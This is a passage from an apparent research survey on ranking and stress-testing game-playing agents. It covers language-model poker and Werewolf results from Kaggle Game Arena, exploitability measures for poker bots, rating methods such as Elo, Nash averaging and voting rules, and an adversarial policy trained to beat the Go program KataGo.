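Within each 100-hand episode, a model can read the full record of earlier hands. The platform also reveals both players' cards after every hand, including folded cards, which normal poker keeps hidden. Models are prompted to stay close to equilibrium play by default and to depart from it when they spot a weakness in the opponent. The format therefore rewards some exploitation. But the record resets after 100 hands, so a model has at most 99 hands of evidence and must work out a counter-strategy while playing. An opponent who had studied thousands of a model's hands beforehand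 could exploit it much more.

Scores are in big blinds won per 100 hands, or BB/100. Because the players swap seats, neither has an advantage and the value of the game is zero. Exploitability is how much an agent would lose per 100 hands to a best response. A player who immediately folded every hand would lose at most 75 BB/100, because each fold loses half a big blind in one seat and a whole big blind in the other.

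| Model | BB/100 | 95% interval | Hands in which it chose to put money in | Folds big blind to a raise | Re-raises from big blind |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | +46.6 | 40 to 54 | 96% | 8% | 35% |
| o3 | +29.7 | 22 to 38 | 89% | 22% | 34% |
| Grok 4 | +27.1 | 15 to 39 | 92% | 13% | 57% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | +17.6 | 12 to 24 | 83% | 23% | 12% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | +12.8 | 6 to 20 | 87% | 14% | 16% |
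| Gemini 3 Flash | +5.5 | 0 to 12 | 69% | 34% | 16% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | −10.1 | −18 to −2 | 79% | 24% | 29% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | −15.2 | −19 to −11 | 55% | 44% | 6% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | −19.2 | −27 to −10 | 81% | 23% | 31% |
| GPT-5 mini | −94.9 | −103 to −87 | 90% | 21% | 18% |

The order differs sharply from the one in chess, where Gemini 3 Pro came first. GPT-5 mini lost more than it would have by folding every hand, and it accounts for about 68% of the four losing models' total losses. Because one model's winnings are another's losses, the profits at the top of the table depend heavily on how well each model did against this one very weak opponent.

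### Winning chips and winning matches

Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues also report each model's match win rate against every other model. Grok 4 finished third in the tournament but looks much weaker by this measure. It had a winning record in only three of its nine pairings, although it won 90% of its matches against GPT-5 mini, the most one-sided result in the tournament.

The three models Grok 4 beat included GPT-5 mini but not GPT-5.2 or o3, so it beat only two of the other six and failed to beat four. Only three of those six made a profit in the tournament, so at least one model that lost chips overall drew level with Grok 4 or beat it. Grok 4's high average came from large wins in a few pairings.

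GPT-5 mini shows the opposite pattern. It finished far behind every other model in chips, yet it won 55% of its matches against Gemini 3 Flash and 65% against Gemini 3 Pro. If a match is one 100-hand episode, each pairing had 200 matches, and a result near 50% has a margin of error of about seven points. Luck could therefore explain the 55%, but probably not the 65%.

Gemini 3 Pro's caution may explain how a player as weak as GPT-5 mini could beat it. GPT-5 mini raised 98% of the time from the small blind, and Gemini 3 Pro folded its big blind to 44% of the raises it faced. At those average rates, GPT-5 mini would collect more than 20 big blinds per match from these folds alone. That is enough to win many matches narrowly, but a player who loses a single all-in pot loses 100 big blinds.

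Match wins and chip totals can therefore disagree even between two players, without any cycle. A player who wins nine matches by 10 big blinds each and loses the tenth by 200 has won 90% of the matches but lost 110 big blinds overall. An arena's operators have to choose between the two measures before they report a worst matchup, and chip totals are what matter to someone playing for money.

Does the ranking survive without GPT-5 mini? Each model played an equal share of its hands against each of nine opponents, so its average over the other eight is

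new average = (9 × old average − margin against GPT-5 mini) / 8

If GPT-5 mini had lost the same amount to everyone, then without its matches Grok 4 would drop from +27.1 to about +18.6 BB/100 and keep third place, while Gemini 3 Flash would go from a small profit to a loss of about 5.7. But the margins probably varied a lot. Grok 4 would fall behind Claude Opus 4.5 if it won at least 86 BB/100 more from GPT-5 mini than Opus did. This is quite possible, because the average model won 95 BB/100 from GPT-5 mini and Grok 4 dominated it more than any other model did. Finding the true ranking requires the chip margin in each pairing, which anyone can compute from the hand records that Kaggle released.

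The reported match results also suggest a cycle. GPT-5 mini beat both Gemini models and lost to the other seven. If either Gemini model beat one of those seven, then GPT-5 mini beat a Gemini model that beat a third model that beat GPT-5 mini. Neither GPT-5.2 nor o3 lost to a Gemini model, so the third model would have to be Grok 4, one of the two Claude models, DeepSeek V3.2 or Grok 4.1 Fast.

There is no such cycle only if Gemini 3 Flash beat no one, except possibly Gemini 3 Pro, despite making an overall profit. That seems unlikely, though it is possible given how far Grok 4's chip and match results diverged. A cycle through Gemini 3 Flash would still be weak evidence because it would rely on GPT-5 mini's 55%, and a cycle through Gemini 3 Pro would be more convincing. Neither would prove that there was also a cycle in chips.

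### GPT-5.2, which beat everyone

GPT-5.2 won between 57% and 76% of its matches against each opponent, and its average winnings were clearly ahead of second place. Removing a weak opponent or publishing its worst matchup would not make its match record look bad.

Vals AI's *Poker Agent* reports a ten-seat game with a different pool of 17 models, in which GPT-5.2 also had the highest rating and Gemini 3 Flash and Grok 4.1 Fast were only marginally behind. Those two models came sixth and ninth in Game Arena's heads-up tournament, so the change of format and opponents mattered a great deal for them. GPT-5.2 led in both, which is evidence of general strength but doesn't show how it would do against an opponent fitted to it.

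GPT-5.2 chose to put money into 96% of its hands and folded its big blind to only 7.6% of raises, the lowest rate in the tournament. A player who defends almost every hand must often continue with poor cards, so an opponent could try to exploit GPT-5.2 by raising with fewer and better hands, then betting them heavily.

This plan might fail, because the 7.6% depends on the opponents GPT-5.2 faced. The other nine models raised from the small blind about 83% of the time on average, so they often raised with poor cards, and defending widely against them made sense. GPT-5.2 might fold more against someone who raised less. Its hands against Gemini 3 Pro, which raised only 53% of the time, could test this.

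Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues did not compute a best response to GPT-5.2, so its exploitability remains unknown even after 180,000 hands.

### The Annual Computer Poker Competition

Poker researchers had already faced this problem with conventional programs. For years, research groups and independent programmers entered their best programs in the Annual Computer Poker Competition, where the programs played each other over very large numbers of hands. Each player started every hand with 200 big blinds.

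The 2016 no-limit results come from an instant-runoff ranking, which repeatedly drops the lowest scorer and recalculates the averages over the remaining programs. A very weak entrant like GPT-5 mini can't decide the order at the top under this rule, because its hands stop counting once it is dropped. Carnegie Mellon University's Baby Tartanian8 won. Eric Jackson's Slumbot lost to it by only about 1.2 BB/100, and third-placed Act1 lost an average of 1.7 BB/100 to the other two.

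All three programs relied on a simplified version of the game, because no-limit hold'em as played in the competition has more than 10^160 decision points, too many to solve directly. Programmers grouped similar hands and treated each group as one hand (card abstraction), and they allowed only a few bet sizes (betting abstraction). Each program computed a near-equilibrium strategy for this smaller game in advance. During play, it translated each real bet into the most similar bet in the smaller game.

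Researchers hoped that near-equilibrium play in the small game would be nearly unexploitable in the full one. They could check this in limit hold'em, where the rules fix the size of every bet. That game has about 10^14 decision points, few enough to compute a best response to a program and measure its exploitability exactly. Researchers used that measurement to guide their work, and eventually *Heads-Up Limit Hold'em Poker Is Solved* (Bowling, Burch and colleagues, 2017) reported that the game was essentially weakly solved. Researchers building no-limit programs had only tournament results to guide them.

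### Local best response

Lisý and Bowling (2016), in *Equilibrium Approximation Quality of Current No-Limit Poker Bots*, filled this gap with an exploiter simple enough to run on the full no-limit game. Their method, local best response, requires access to the program's strategy, meaning the probability of each action in any situation with any pair of private cards.

A hand then proceeds as follows:

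1. The exploiter looks at its own two cards and starts by treating every pair that the program could hold as equally likely. The list of probabilities for these pairs is called the program's range.
2. Whenever the program acts, the exploiter multiplies the probability of each pair by the program's chance of taking that action with it, then rescales the results to add up to one. If the program raises four times as often with two aces as with two sixes, a raise makes the aces four times as likely relative to the sixes.
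3. When its own turn comes, the exploiter goes through all the ways the remaining shared cards could fall and works out w, its chance of winning against the range.
4. It estimates the value of calling as w × pot − (1 − w) × cost of the call. Folding has a value of zero.
5. For each bet it is considering, it asks which pairs the program would fold. This gives the chance f of an immediate fold and a new chance of winning, w′, against the pairs that would stay in.
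6. It takes the action with the highest estimated value, or folds if none is above zero.

When the exploiter has nothing to call, the value of betting an amount b is

f × pot + (1 − f) × [w′ × (pot + b) − (1 − w′) × b]

Suppose the pot is 10 big blinds and the exploiter has a 40% chance of winning. Checking is worth 4 big blinds. If the exploiter bets 10, the program folds 60% of the time, and the exploiter wins 30% of the hands in which the program calls. Betting is worth 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × (0.3 × 20 − 0.7 × 10) = 5.6 big blinds, so the exploiter bets.

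The method is "local" because it looks only one action ahead. It assumes that if the program doesn't fold at once, both players will check or call until the end. That is often wrong, so the exploiter usually wins less than a true best response would. But the exploiter makes only legal plays, so its average winnings are still a lower bound on the program's exploitability, apart from sampling error.

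### Worse than folding every hand

Lisý and Bowling tested two University of Alberta programs, both called Hyperborean, and the second- and third-placed programs from 2016. They also tested an experimental program that distinguished every pair of cards but used very few bet sizes. These are the exploiter's winnings, converted to BB/100:

| Program | Exploiter only calls or folds | Adds pot-sized and all-in bets, last two rounds | Chooses among 56 bets, last two rounds |
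|---|---|---|---|
| Hyperborean 2013 | 105 | 404 | 506 |
| Hyperborean 2014 | 72 | 385 | 468 |
| Slumbot 2016 | 52 | 402 | 376 |
| Act1 2016 | 41 | 260 | 330 |
| No card abstraction | −42 | −54 | 240 |

Folding every hand loses 75 BB/100. Every competition program lost more than four times that in its worst test, while fewer than 2.4 BB/100 separated the top three in their one-on-one matches in 2016. Slumbot had finished ahead of Act1, yet the exploiter won less from Act1 than from Slumbot. The exploiter's winnings are only lower bounds on exploitability, so they can't prove which program was more exploitable, but the tournament order was clearly a poor guide to how much an exploiter could win.

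Lisý and Bowling did not test the winner because its developers couldn't support the experiment in time. They expected it to be highly exploitable too. It had met the competition's disk space limit by using purification, which simplifies a strategy by replacing mixtures of actions with a single one.

The competition programs' main weakness was their treatment of cards. The exploiter beat both Hyperboreans by more than 470 BB/100 even when it used only bet sizes from their simplified games. In those tests the programs never had to translate an unfamiliar bet, so their losses must have come mostly from treating different hands as the same.

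The experimental program without card abstraction avoided this problem and beat the exploiter when the exploiter used only bets the program was built to handle. A full best response limited to those few bets would have won only 9 BB/100. With 56 bets to choose from, the exploiter won 240 BB/100, because the program had to treat many of them as if they were a different size. Lisý and Bowling's first test alone would have made the program look almost unbeatable.

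The exploiter's own flaws could also hide a weakness in its opponent. It won only 76 BB/100 from Slumbot when it could use all 56 bets from the first round, but 376 when it had to wait until the last two rounds to bet. With the earlier start, it bet too much before it had learned much about its opponent's cards.

These losses show what an opponent with full knowledge of a program's strategy could win. Tournament opponents cannot see the program's probabilities, and one working only from observed play might win much less. But the weakness is large enough that an opponent with incomplete knowledge could still win a lot, and owners of a poker program cannot count on its strategy staying secret.

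### Later programs, and language models against one of them

Lisý and Bowling concluded that programs would need a substantially different approach to come close to equilibrium in the full game. *GTO Wizard Benchmark* (Provost, Ilenic and colleagues, 2026) reports that developers then used neural networks and solved limited parts of the game, and that by the late 2010s their programs played no-limit hold'em at a superhuman level. The annual competition ended in 2018, partly because its limits on computing no longer suited such programs.

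GTO Wizard AI, a commercial program from the company where Provost and colleagues work, computes its strategy during play instead of looking it up in a simplified game. It beat Slumbot, the 2018 champion, by 19.4 BB/100 over 150,000 hands. Local best response won about 400 BB/100 from the 2016 version. The versions differ, and local best response had access to Slumbot's strategy, but the change of version alone is unlikely to explain a twentyfold difference. GTO Wizard AI plays well against all opponents without adapting to them, whereas local best response fits every decision to its opponent.

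Provost and colleagues state that GTO Wizard AI's own exploitability is close to zero. They do not report a measurement, and a win over Slumbot is weak support for the claim, given how exploitable Slumbot had been. It is still a useful opponent for language models. Three of the models they tested had also played in Game Arena, and their order was different:

| Model | Game Arena, BB/100 | Against GTO Wizard AI, BB/100 |
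|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | +27.1 | −60 ± 15.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | +17.6 | −22.3 ± 10.1 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | −15.2 | −30.1 ± 7.5 |

Grok 4 went from best of the three to worst and did about as badly as a program that always folds, which lost 64.6. Its style may explain this. In Game Arena, it re-raised 57% of the time when an opponent raised its big blind. Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues say this worked mainly by exploiting weaker opponents. A stronger player wouldn't fold so often. The conditions also differed, since the models playing GTO Wizard AI had 200 big blinds and no record of earlier hands. With only 5,000 hands per model, the gap between Grok 4 and Gemini 3 Pro could also be partly luck.

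Provost and colleagues did not test GPT-5.2, but their always-folding program allows a rough comparison between it and GTO Wizard AI. The program would have lost 75 BB/100 if GTO Wizard AI had never folded first. The size of its actual, smaller loss implies that GTO Wizard AI played at least about 86% of its hands from the small blind, give or take a few points. GPT-5.2 raised 92% of the time from that seat in Game Arena, with smaller stacks, so playing most hands there is not obviously a mistake. This calculation can't be used to estimate how often GTO Wizard AI folds its big blind, where GPT-5.2 stood out most.

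The newest models lost more slowly. The best of them, GPT-5.3 at extra-high reasoning, lost 16 BB/100, compared with 136 for GPT-4. These losses are lower bounds on exploitability, but a strong opponent that never adapts misses one kind of weakness. Like the random player in rock-paper-scissors, a fixed equilibrium strategy wins nothing from a model that chooses reasonable actions in predictable proportions. Provost and colleagues noticed GPT-5.3 re-raised from the big blind only with its best hands, so an observant opponent would know to fold. They think the models are probably highly exploitable, but they did not build an opponent to test this.

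Cost is a serious obstacle. *PokerSkill* (2026) tests GPT-5.5 and two versions of Claude Opus against only one opponent, GTO Wizard AI, and the tests still cost more than $2,500. The paper uses only that opponent partly because a statistical method available with it removes much of the luck from the results. By the paper's estimate, other opponents would require about 30 times as many hands.

Local best response would cost far more because it requires the model's decision for every possible pair of cards, of which there are 1,326 before any cards are known. Under Lisý and Bowling's formula, considering just two bet sizes could take up to 2,653 times as much computing as an ordinary hand. *PokerSkill* reports a cost of seven cents per hand for Claude Opus 4.6, so the maximum would be about $186 per hand, or more than $900,000 for 5,000 hands. An affordable exploiter for a language model would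 have to learn from the hands the model plays.

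## Werewolf on Kaggle Game Arena: a ranking without cycles, and ratings that reweight opponents

The match results in poker suggested a cycle, but the results in Game Arena's third game, Werewolf, showed none. The Werewolf results cover 31,472 games among eight models and are the best evidence so far that a single ranking can describe language agents well.

Werewolf resembles the Secret Mafia event at MindGames, with two werewolves in place of the mafia. The other six players form the village: a seer, who learns one player's role each night; a doctor, who protects one player each night; and four ordinary villagers.

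A model's win rate in this game depends partly on which side it plays. Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues had Gemini 3 Pro play all eight seats for 500 games under the usual rules, and the village won 73% of them. The seer could announce its role immediately, and the doctor could then protect it every night. The researchers stopped the doctor from protecting itself, or from protecting the same player two nights in a row. They also made tied votes eliminate nobody and rotated the order of speaking and voting. With these changes, the village's win rate fell to 57%.

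### Four methods, one order

Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues ranked the models in four ways:

| Model | Elo | Rivals beaten (Copeland) | Rank by Ranked Pairs, with 95% interval | Official rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 151 | 7 | 1 | +0.10% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 124 | 6 | 2 (2 to 3) | −0.36% |
| GPT-5.2 | 122 | 5 | 3 (2 to 4) | −1.12% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 110 | 4 | 4 (3 to 4) | −1.31% |
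| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 96 | 3 | 5 | −3.67% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 50 | 2 | 6 (6 to 7) | −5.23% |
| Grok 4 | 39 | 1 | 7 (6 to 7) | −5.28% |
| GPT-5 mini | 0 | 0 | 8 | −6.78% |

Copeland's method gives a model one point for each rival it has a winning record against and half a point for each rival it is even with. Ranked Pairs goes through the head-to-head results from the most lopsided to the closest and accepts each one unless it would create a cycle with those already accepted. The official rating comes from an equilibrium calculation described below.

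All four methods gave the same order. Gemini 3 Pro had a win rate above 50% against each of the other seven models in the pool. Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues separately estimated how replacing one model with another would change a team's average result. Substituting Gemini 3 Pro improved that result in every role, whichever model it replaced.

To see how much the absence of cycles depended on luck, the researchers drew 1,000 random samples of 31,472 games from the records, with replacement. The samples averaged 0.047 cycles, so at least 95% of them had none. In samples of only 1,000 games, the average rose to about two cycles.

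A single misjudged pair can produce several cycles. Suppose four agents have a clear order, but in a small sample the fourth comes out ahead of the first by chance. That error creates three cycles, one through the second agent, one through the third, and one through both. The second stage of MindGames had only 882 games of Secret Mafia in total, so a few cycles in its results would have been weak evidence that the agents really had no order.

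### Why a team game rarely shows cycles

The lack of cycles is weaker evidence than it seems, because Werewolf players win and lose as teams. Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues counted a head-to-head win for one model over another whenever the first finished a game with the higher score, which happens when the two are on opposite sides and the first one's side wins.

Suppose all eight models play in every game, one in each seat. Games that models A and B both win, or both lose, don't count in their head-to-head record. A's wins over B minus its losses to B therefore equal A's total wins minus B's total wins. A model with more total wins has a winning record against every model with fewer, so the head-to-head records can't form a cycle, however the models play.

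Cycles did appear in the small samples, so the line-ups must have varied. The researchers mention, for example, that one model could play both werewolves. Varied line-ups make cycles possible because A's record in games with B can differ from its record in games with C. But cycles are much more constrained than in a two-player game, where X's results against Y don't limit its results against Z.

The agreement among the four methods is also partly automatic. Copeland and Ranked Pairs must give the same order whenever every pair has a winner and there are no cycles. Elo could have given a different order, since heavy wins over weak opponents raise a rating, but it used the same head-to-head results. The official rating starts from total wins in each role.

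The differences between the models' ratings were also small. First-placed Gemini 3 Pro was 151 Elo points above last-placed GPT-5 mini, so it should win about 70% of their comparisons. In chess, the gap between first and last was 1,325 points. Each Werewolf comparison also depends on six other players, which pulls the results towards 50% and can hide a bad matchup between two models.

### How common cycles are

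Two-player games are a better place to look for cycles. Czarnecki, Gidel and colleagues (2020), in *Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops*, proposed that most games people enjoy have the same structure. If height stands for skill and width for the number of cycles at that level, the game looks like a spinning top. Very bad strategies lose to nearly everything, so they form few cycles. At middle levels of skill there are many styles of play, each of which beats some of the others and loses to the rest. Among the best strategies, skill matters more than style, and cycles are rare again.

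Czarnecki and colleagues proved that the middle of the spinning top can be extremely wide. For example, Go programs could begin each game by placing stones on their own half of the board in an order that spells out a code number. The two programs would then look up their numbers in a prearranged table, and the one listed as the loser would lose on purpose. The table can contain any pattern of results, including a cycle through all the programs. Go allows a cycle of at least 2^1000 strategies, and even tic-tac-toe has 47 strategies that can produce any pattern of results. Nobody would enter programs like these in a tournament, so the proof provides little evidence of how often cycles occur in practice.

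Czarnecki and colleagues created about 1,000 agents for each of several games. They used two standard search methods with different settings and random seeds, and included some agents that tried to lose. After playing the agents against each other, they computed an equilibrium, a mixture of agents that no other agent could beat on average. They set aside the agents in this mixture as the top layer and repeated the calculation with the rest. A layer with many agents is a sign of many cycles at that level.

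In games such as tic-tac-toe and Connect Four, the layers were largest at intermediate skill and shrank as skill rose further. In Blotto, one of the MindGames events, the layers instead kept growing with skill, because stronger play requires mixing more allocations.

The spinning top gives some reason to trust a ranking of very strong players, but it applies less well to language agents:

- Strategies at the very top are close to equilibrium, and leading a pool of language models doesn't show that a model has reached that level.
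- The search agents differed in depth and luck, and none of them was built to beat a particular opponent. Czarnecki and colleagues mention that human players found exploits in OpenAI Five, a program for the video game Dota 2.
- The theory covers two-player zero-sum games, so it doesn't apply to Werewolf.

Bertrand and colleagues looked at results between people. They used 4.7 million online chess games among strong players and 1.7 million games of StarCraft II, a strategy video game. Their method gives each player two numbers, a strength u and a consistency v, and predicts

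log-odds that i beats j = v_i × v_j × (u_i − u_j)

If every v equals 1, this is the Elo model. A player with a larger v beats weaker players and loses to stronger ones more reliably. As long as every v is positive, the player with the greater strength is the favourite, so there are no cycles. Unlike in Elo, though, the log-odds don't have to add up along a chain of players. Bertrand and colleagues describe real games in this sense as transitive but not additive.

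Chess came out fully transitive only when the data was limited to pairs of players who had played each other more than 80 times. StarCraft II looked less transitive than chess even with more than 200 games per pair. The same method classifies Blotto and Kuhn poker, a poker game with a three-card deck, as cyclic.

These labels describe the main pattern in the results and don't rule out smaller cycles. In *Ordinal Potential-based Player Rating*, Vadori and Savani (2023) constructed a set of results with no cycles that the method wrongly splits into two purely cyclic parts. Lanctot and colleagues cite studies that found cycles among Go programs and in human chess, but such cycles can occur in a mostly transitive game.

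A game without cycles can still fail to be additive, and the proof by Hamilton and colleagues implies that its Elo ratings then depend on the schedule. Vadori and Savani showed that, if nobody ties, compressing the win rates until narrow and lopsided wins count almost equally before fitting Elo always gets at least the order right in a game without cycles. An arena could use this correction, but it would need reliable results for every pair.

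### A perfect order can still miss the winning opponent

A pool without cycles can still leave a large coverage gap, as the allocation W (4, 9 and 7) from the Blotto example shows. In a round-robin with X and Y, W beats both, and even its worst matchup is a certain win. X beats Y, so there is no cycle, and every method in the Werewolf table would rank them W, X, Y.

Yet 63 of the 231 possible allocations beat W every time. Adding one of them, (5, 10, 5), to the tournament would create a cycle, because it beats W, W beats X, and X beats it. The tournament had no cycles only because of which three allocations entered.

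The Werewolf results have the same limitation. None of the other seven models had a winning record against Gemini 3 Pro, but the results don't show how it would do in a game with players who had studied its habits, such as how it argues when it is a werewolf. Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues looked for strategies that upset the game's balance and found one, an alliance between the seer and the doctor, but they did not look for strategies that beat a particular model.

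### Nash averaging

Researchers have proposed ratings that don't change when someone fills the pool with copies. In Nash averaging, the method that Balduzzi and colleagues introduced, the arena's results become a game of their own. Two imaginary players each choose an agent to represent them, or a mixture of agents. The payoff is the log-odds that one representative beats the other:

a_ij = ln(chance that i beats j / chance that j beats i)

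An equilibrium of this game is a set of weights p_1, p_2 and so on, one for each agent, such that no agent beats the weighted mixture on average. There may be several equilibria, so the method takes the one that spreads the weight most evenly. Each agent's rating is its average result against that mixture:

rating of i = a_i1 × p_1 + a_i2 × p_2 + ...

No rating can be above zero, because an agent with a positive rating would beat the mixture.

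Log-odds are infinite when a result is certain, so suppose that X beats Y, Y beats Z and Z beats X in 99% of games instead of all of them. The log-odds are then 4.6 in each case. With weights of one third each, X gains 4.6 against Y, loses 4.6 against Z and draws with itself, for a rating of zero. The same goes for Y and Z. If W also wins 99% of its games against the others, and the mixed player M still averages 50% against X, Y and Z, the method gives these results:

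| Pool | Weights | Ratings |
|---|---|---|
| X, Y, Z | one third each | all 0 |
| X, eight Ys, Z | one third each for X and Z, one twenty-fourth for each Y | all 0 |
| X, Y, Z, M | one quarter each | all 0 |
| X, Y, Z, W | everything on W | W 0, the others −4.6 |

The seven extra Ys changed nothing, whereas under Elo they had raised X 342 points above the Ys. The copies share the weight that a single Y would have had. Balduzzi and colleagues proved that this holds for any redundant agent.

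But Nash averaging doesn't measure an agent's worst matchup. In the third row, X gets the same rating as M, although X loses 99% of its games to Z and M breaks even with everyone. As in an ordinary average, an agent's wins over one opponent can offset its losses to another.

The coverage gap also remains. In the first three rows, the equal mixture of X, Y and Z is unbeatable within the pool, but W, which isn't in the pool, beats all three. Once W enters, their ratings drop from 0 to −4.6, which corresponds to a 1% chance of winning. Balduzzi and colleagues acknowledge that their method is only as good as the data ("garbage in, garbage out") and recommend using it with a diverse set of agents.

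A further problem is that a few lucky games in one close pairing can change the ratings abruptly. In one example, the first agent beats the second 82% of the time, the second beats the third 82% of the time, and the first and third are almost even. If the third has a tiny edge over the first, there is a cycle, and all three agents get a rating of zero. If the first has the edge instead, there is no cycle, all the weight moves to the first agent, and the second agent's rating falls to −1.5, which is equivalent to an 18% chance of winning.

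The same example shows how a bad matchup can have no effect on an agent's rating. After the change, the third agent loses 82% of its games to the second, but its rating is still about zero because the equilibrium gives the second agent no weight.

Balduzzi and colleagues also applied Nash averaging to 20 agents, including programs and a human baseline, on 54 Atari games. In this version, one imaginary player chooses agents and the other chooses the games that are hardest for them. Human performance tied with the best programs. They concluded that the collection contained too many games that suit programs, and that this partly explained claims of better-than-human performance. Lanctot and colleagues object that the method can rate agents on just a few tasks while ignoring most of the data, and that its results are sensitive to which agents are included.

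### Voting methods

Lanctot and colleagues prefer to treat evaluation as an election. Each game or task is a voter that ranks the agents by how well they did, and a voting rule combines the rankings. The method needs no common scale of scores, so a chess result and a poker result could count as two votes.

An agent that beats every other agent head to head is called a Condorcet winner, a term from the study of elections. Copeland and Ranked Pairs always rank such an agent first when there is one, but Elo doesn't always do so. Lanctot and colleagues give an example with three agents in which one has a winning record against both rivals, yet has the same Elo rating as an agent that beats only one. Identifying the Condorcet winner is useful to someone worried about bad matchups, because its win rate must be above 50% even in its worst matchup in the pool.

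Copies of an agent affect the rankings under some voting rules but not others. In the pool with one X, eight Ys and one Z, Copeland's method gives X 8 points, each Y 4½ and Z 1, so X comes first and Z last, as under Elo. Ranked Pairs and a few other rules have the clone consistency that Lanctot and colleagues want.

Lanctot and colleagues prefer a rule called maximal lotteries, which also resists copies. It works much like Nash averaging, but uses the margin of votes between two agents in place of the log-odds. It assigns weights to the agents, and those in a cycle, such as X, Y and Z, share the weight. To get a full ranking, they set aside the group of agents with positive weight and repeat the calculation with the rest. The groups show which agents the results can't put in order. In Game Arena's Werewolf data, each group would contain a single model because there were no cycles.

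*Deviation Ratings* (2025) describes Nash averaging as a rediscovery of maximal lotteries, extended to any two-player zero-sum payoffs. Later researchers used equilibria to rate strategies in games with more players and other kinds of payoffs, but adding copies of a strategy could change the ratings. *Deviation Ratings* proposes a general method that avoids this problem. That would help an arena for auctions or negotiation, where ten versions of one model might otherwise distort the results.

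### Game Arena's official rating

The official Werewolf rating is also an equilibrium rating. Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues adapted it from *Re-evaluating Open-Ended Evaluation of Large Language Models* by Liu, Gemp and colleagues (2025). Their aim was to stop a model from ranking highly by doing well in frequent, easy situations while failing in critical ones. The calculation has four steps:

1. For each model and each role, divide the model's wins in that role by the games it played in it. This gives a win rate v(model, role).
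2. Set up a game with three imaginary players. One picks a role, and the other two each pick a model. If they pick models A and B, A's side receives v(A, role) − v(B, role), and B's side receives the opposite. The player who picks the role receives the size of the difference, whichever model is ahead, and so prefers roles that separate the models.
3. Find a correlated equilibrium. In this kind of equilibrium, a coordinator draws a role and two models at random and tells each player its own part, and no player can gain by ignoring the advice. Of all such equilibria, take the one that spreads its choices most widely.
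4. Rate each model by its average result against the roles and rival models that the coordinator draws.

Before the third step, the researchers also adjust the win-rate differences for noise, so that a role with erratic results has less influence.

This corrects well for the luck of the roles. The formula compares werewolves with werewolves and seers with seers, so a model no longer gains or loses by playing werewolf unusually often. It also shows weaknesses in particular roles, such as the poor results of Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Grok 4.1 Fast as the seer. The researchers suggest that both models struggled to share what they knew without attracting suspicion.

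But the first step averages each model's results over all its opponents, so the equilibrium calculation has no information about weaknesses against particular opponents. Suppose a model always loses as a werewolf when a certain rival is in the village, but wins 70% of its other werewolf games. If that rival is there in a tenth of the games, the model's win rate as a werewolf is 0.9 × 70%, or 63%. A model that wins 63% of its werewolf games whoever is in the village gets the same werewolf score, and no choice of weights in the later steps can distinguish the two.

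Copies can therefore also distort this formula's ratings. For Blotto, which has only one role, the formula starts from the average scores. In the round-robin with eight Ys, these are 0.89 for X, 0.5 for each Y and 0.11 for Z. X has the highest average, so it is the best choice whatever the other side picks, and the equilibrium consists of X alone. Without the adjustment for noise, X gets a rating of 0, each Y gets −0.39 and Z gets −0.78. With eight Zs instead, Y comes first and X last. Nash averaging on the full table of pairings would have rated X, Y and Z equally in both pools.

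The published Werewolf ratings look like the result of an equilibrium that puts nearly all the weight on Gemini 3 Pro, because its rating is within the margin of error of zero and all the others are lower. If so, reweighting the opponents had little effect here, and the other ratings mostly measure how far each model's win rates fell short of Gemini 3 Pro's.

Keeping opponents separate would be difficult in an eight-player game. Even if every game used all eight models once, there would be 840 ways to assign them to roles, leaving about 37 games for each. If models can appear more than once, there are 760,320 possible line-ups, more than 24 times the number of games.

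Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues tried a middle course by ranking all 28 pairs of models as teammates. One pair beat another if both of its members won and both members of the other pair lost. Many pairs were too close to separate. The researchers suggest that missing data may be why, since 368 of the 756 comparisons had no results. But 336 of those were between pairs that share a model, which the definition excludes, so only 32 were actually missing. More games might still separate the pairs, but the missing comparisons probably weren't the main obstacle.

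## Go: a top-rated program beaten by an opponent trained against it

None of the arenas described so far trained an opponent to beat its top-rated agent. Researchers did this with an opponent trained against KataGo, then the strongest publicly available Go program. It won nearly every game against KataGo, although beginners could beat this opponent.

In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on a grid of 19 by 19 lines. Connected stones of one colour form a group, and the empty points next to it are its liberties. A player captures an opponent's group by filling its last liberty. The game ends when both players pass, and whoever controls more of the board wins.

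### KataGo's rating before the attack

David Wu published KataGo, a program that learned Go by playing against itself, in 2019. Its neural network suggests moves and estimates the chance of winning from a given position, and a tree search uses the network to look ahead. Search is measured in visits, roughly the number of positions examined before each move. Even without search, KataGo played about as well as a top-100 European player.

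In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) attacked KataGo's June 2022 network. They estimated that at 512 visits per move, the network would rate about 4500 Elo on a list of professional players. The world's top player was rated 3845, so the estimate implied that KataGo would win about 98% of games against that player.

This figure is based partly on the record of ELF OpenGo, an older program that had won all 20 of its games against four of the world's top 30 players. Wang and colleagues took that record to mean that ELF would beat the best human at least 90% of the time. KataGo's first published version was slightly stronger than ELF, and games among KataGo's own networks linked that version to the one from 2022. The estimate therefore rested on 20 games against humans, all played by a different program, and many games between programs trained in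 much the same way. As Wang and colleagues acknowledge, it also assumes that strength is transitive.

### Training against a frozen copy

Wang and colleagues trained a much smaller network to beat KataGo by having it play a fixed copy of the program. They only needed to be able to run this copy on any position, whereas the poker exploiter described earlier needed a program's complete strategy. Their exploiter learned only from its own moves, since it had to beat KataGo and not imitate it. When it searched ahead, it used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies.

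A network that starts with random moves would lose every game to a program this strong and learn little, so the researchers first trained the exploiter against an early, weak version of KataGo. Each time it won often enough, they moved it to a later version, and eventually to the 2022 network with increasing amounts of search.

The first exploiter won by getting KataGo to pass while the exploiter was ahead under the scoring rules, then passing too. It won 99.9% of games against a version of KataGo that played without search, after training with 0.13% of the compute used to train KataGo. The researchers then stopped KataGo from passing too early, and this exploiter lost all 1,000 games in the next test.

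A second exploiter, trained against the patched program, won all 1,000 games against the original KataGo playing without search. It also won 97.3% of 1,000 games when KataGo used 4,096 visits per move, far more than it needs to outplay the best humans. If each side takes black and white equally often, the value of the game is ½, so KataGo's exploitability at that setting was at least about 0.47 out of a possible 0.5.

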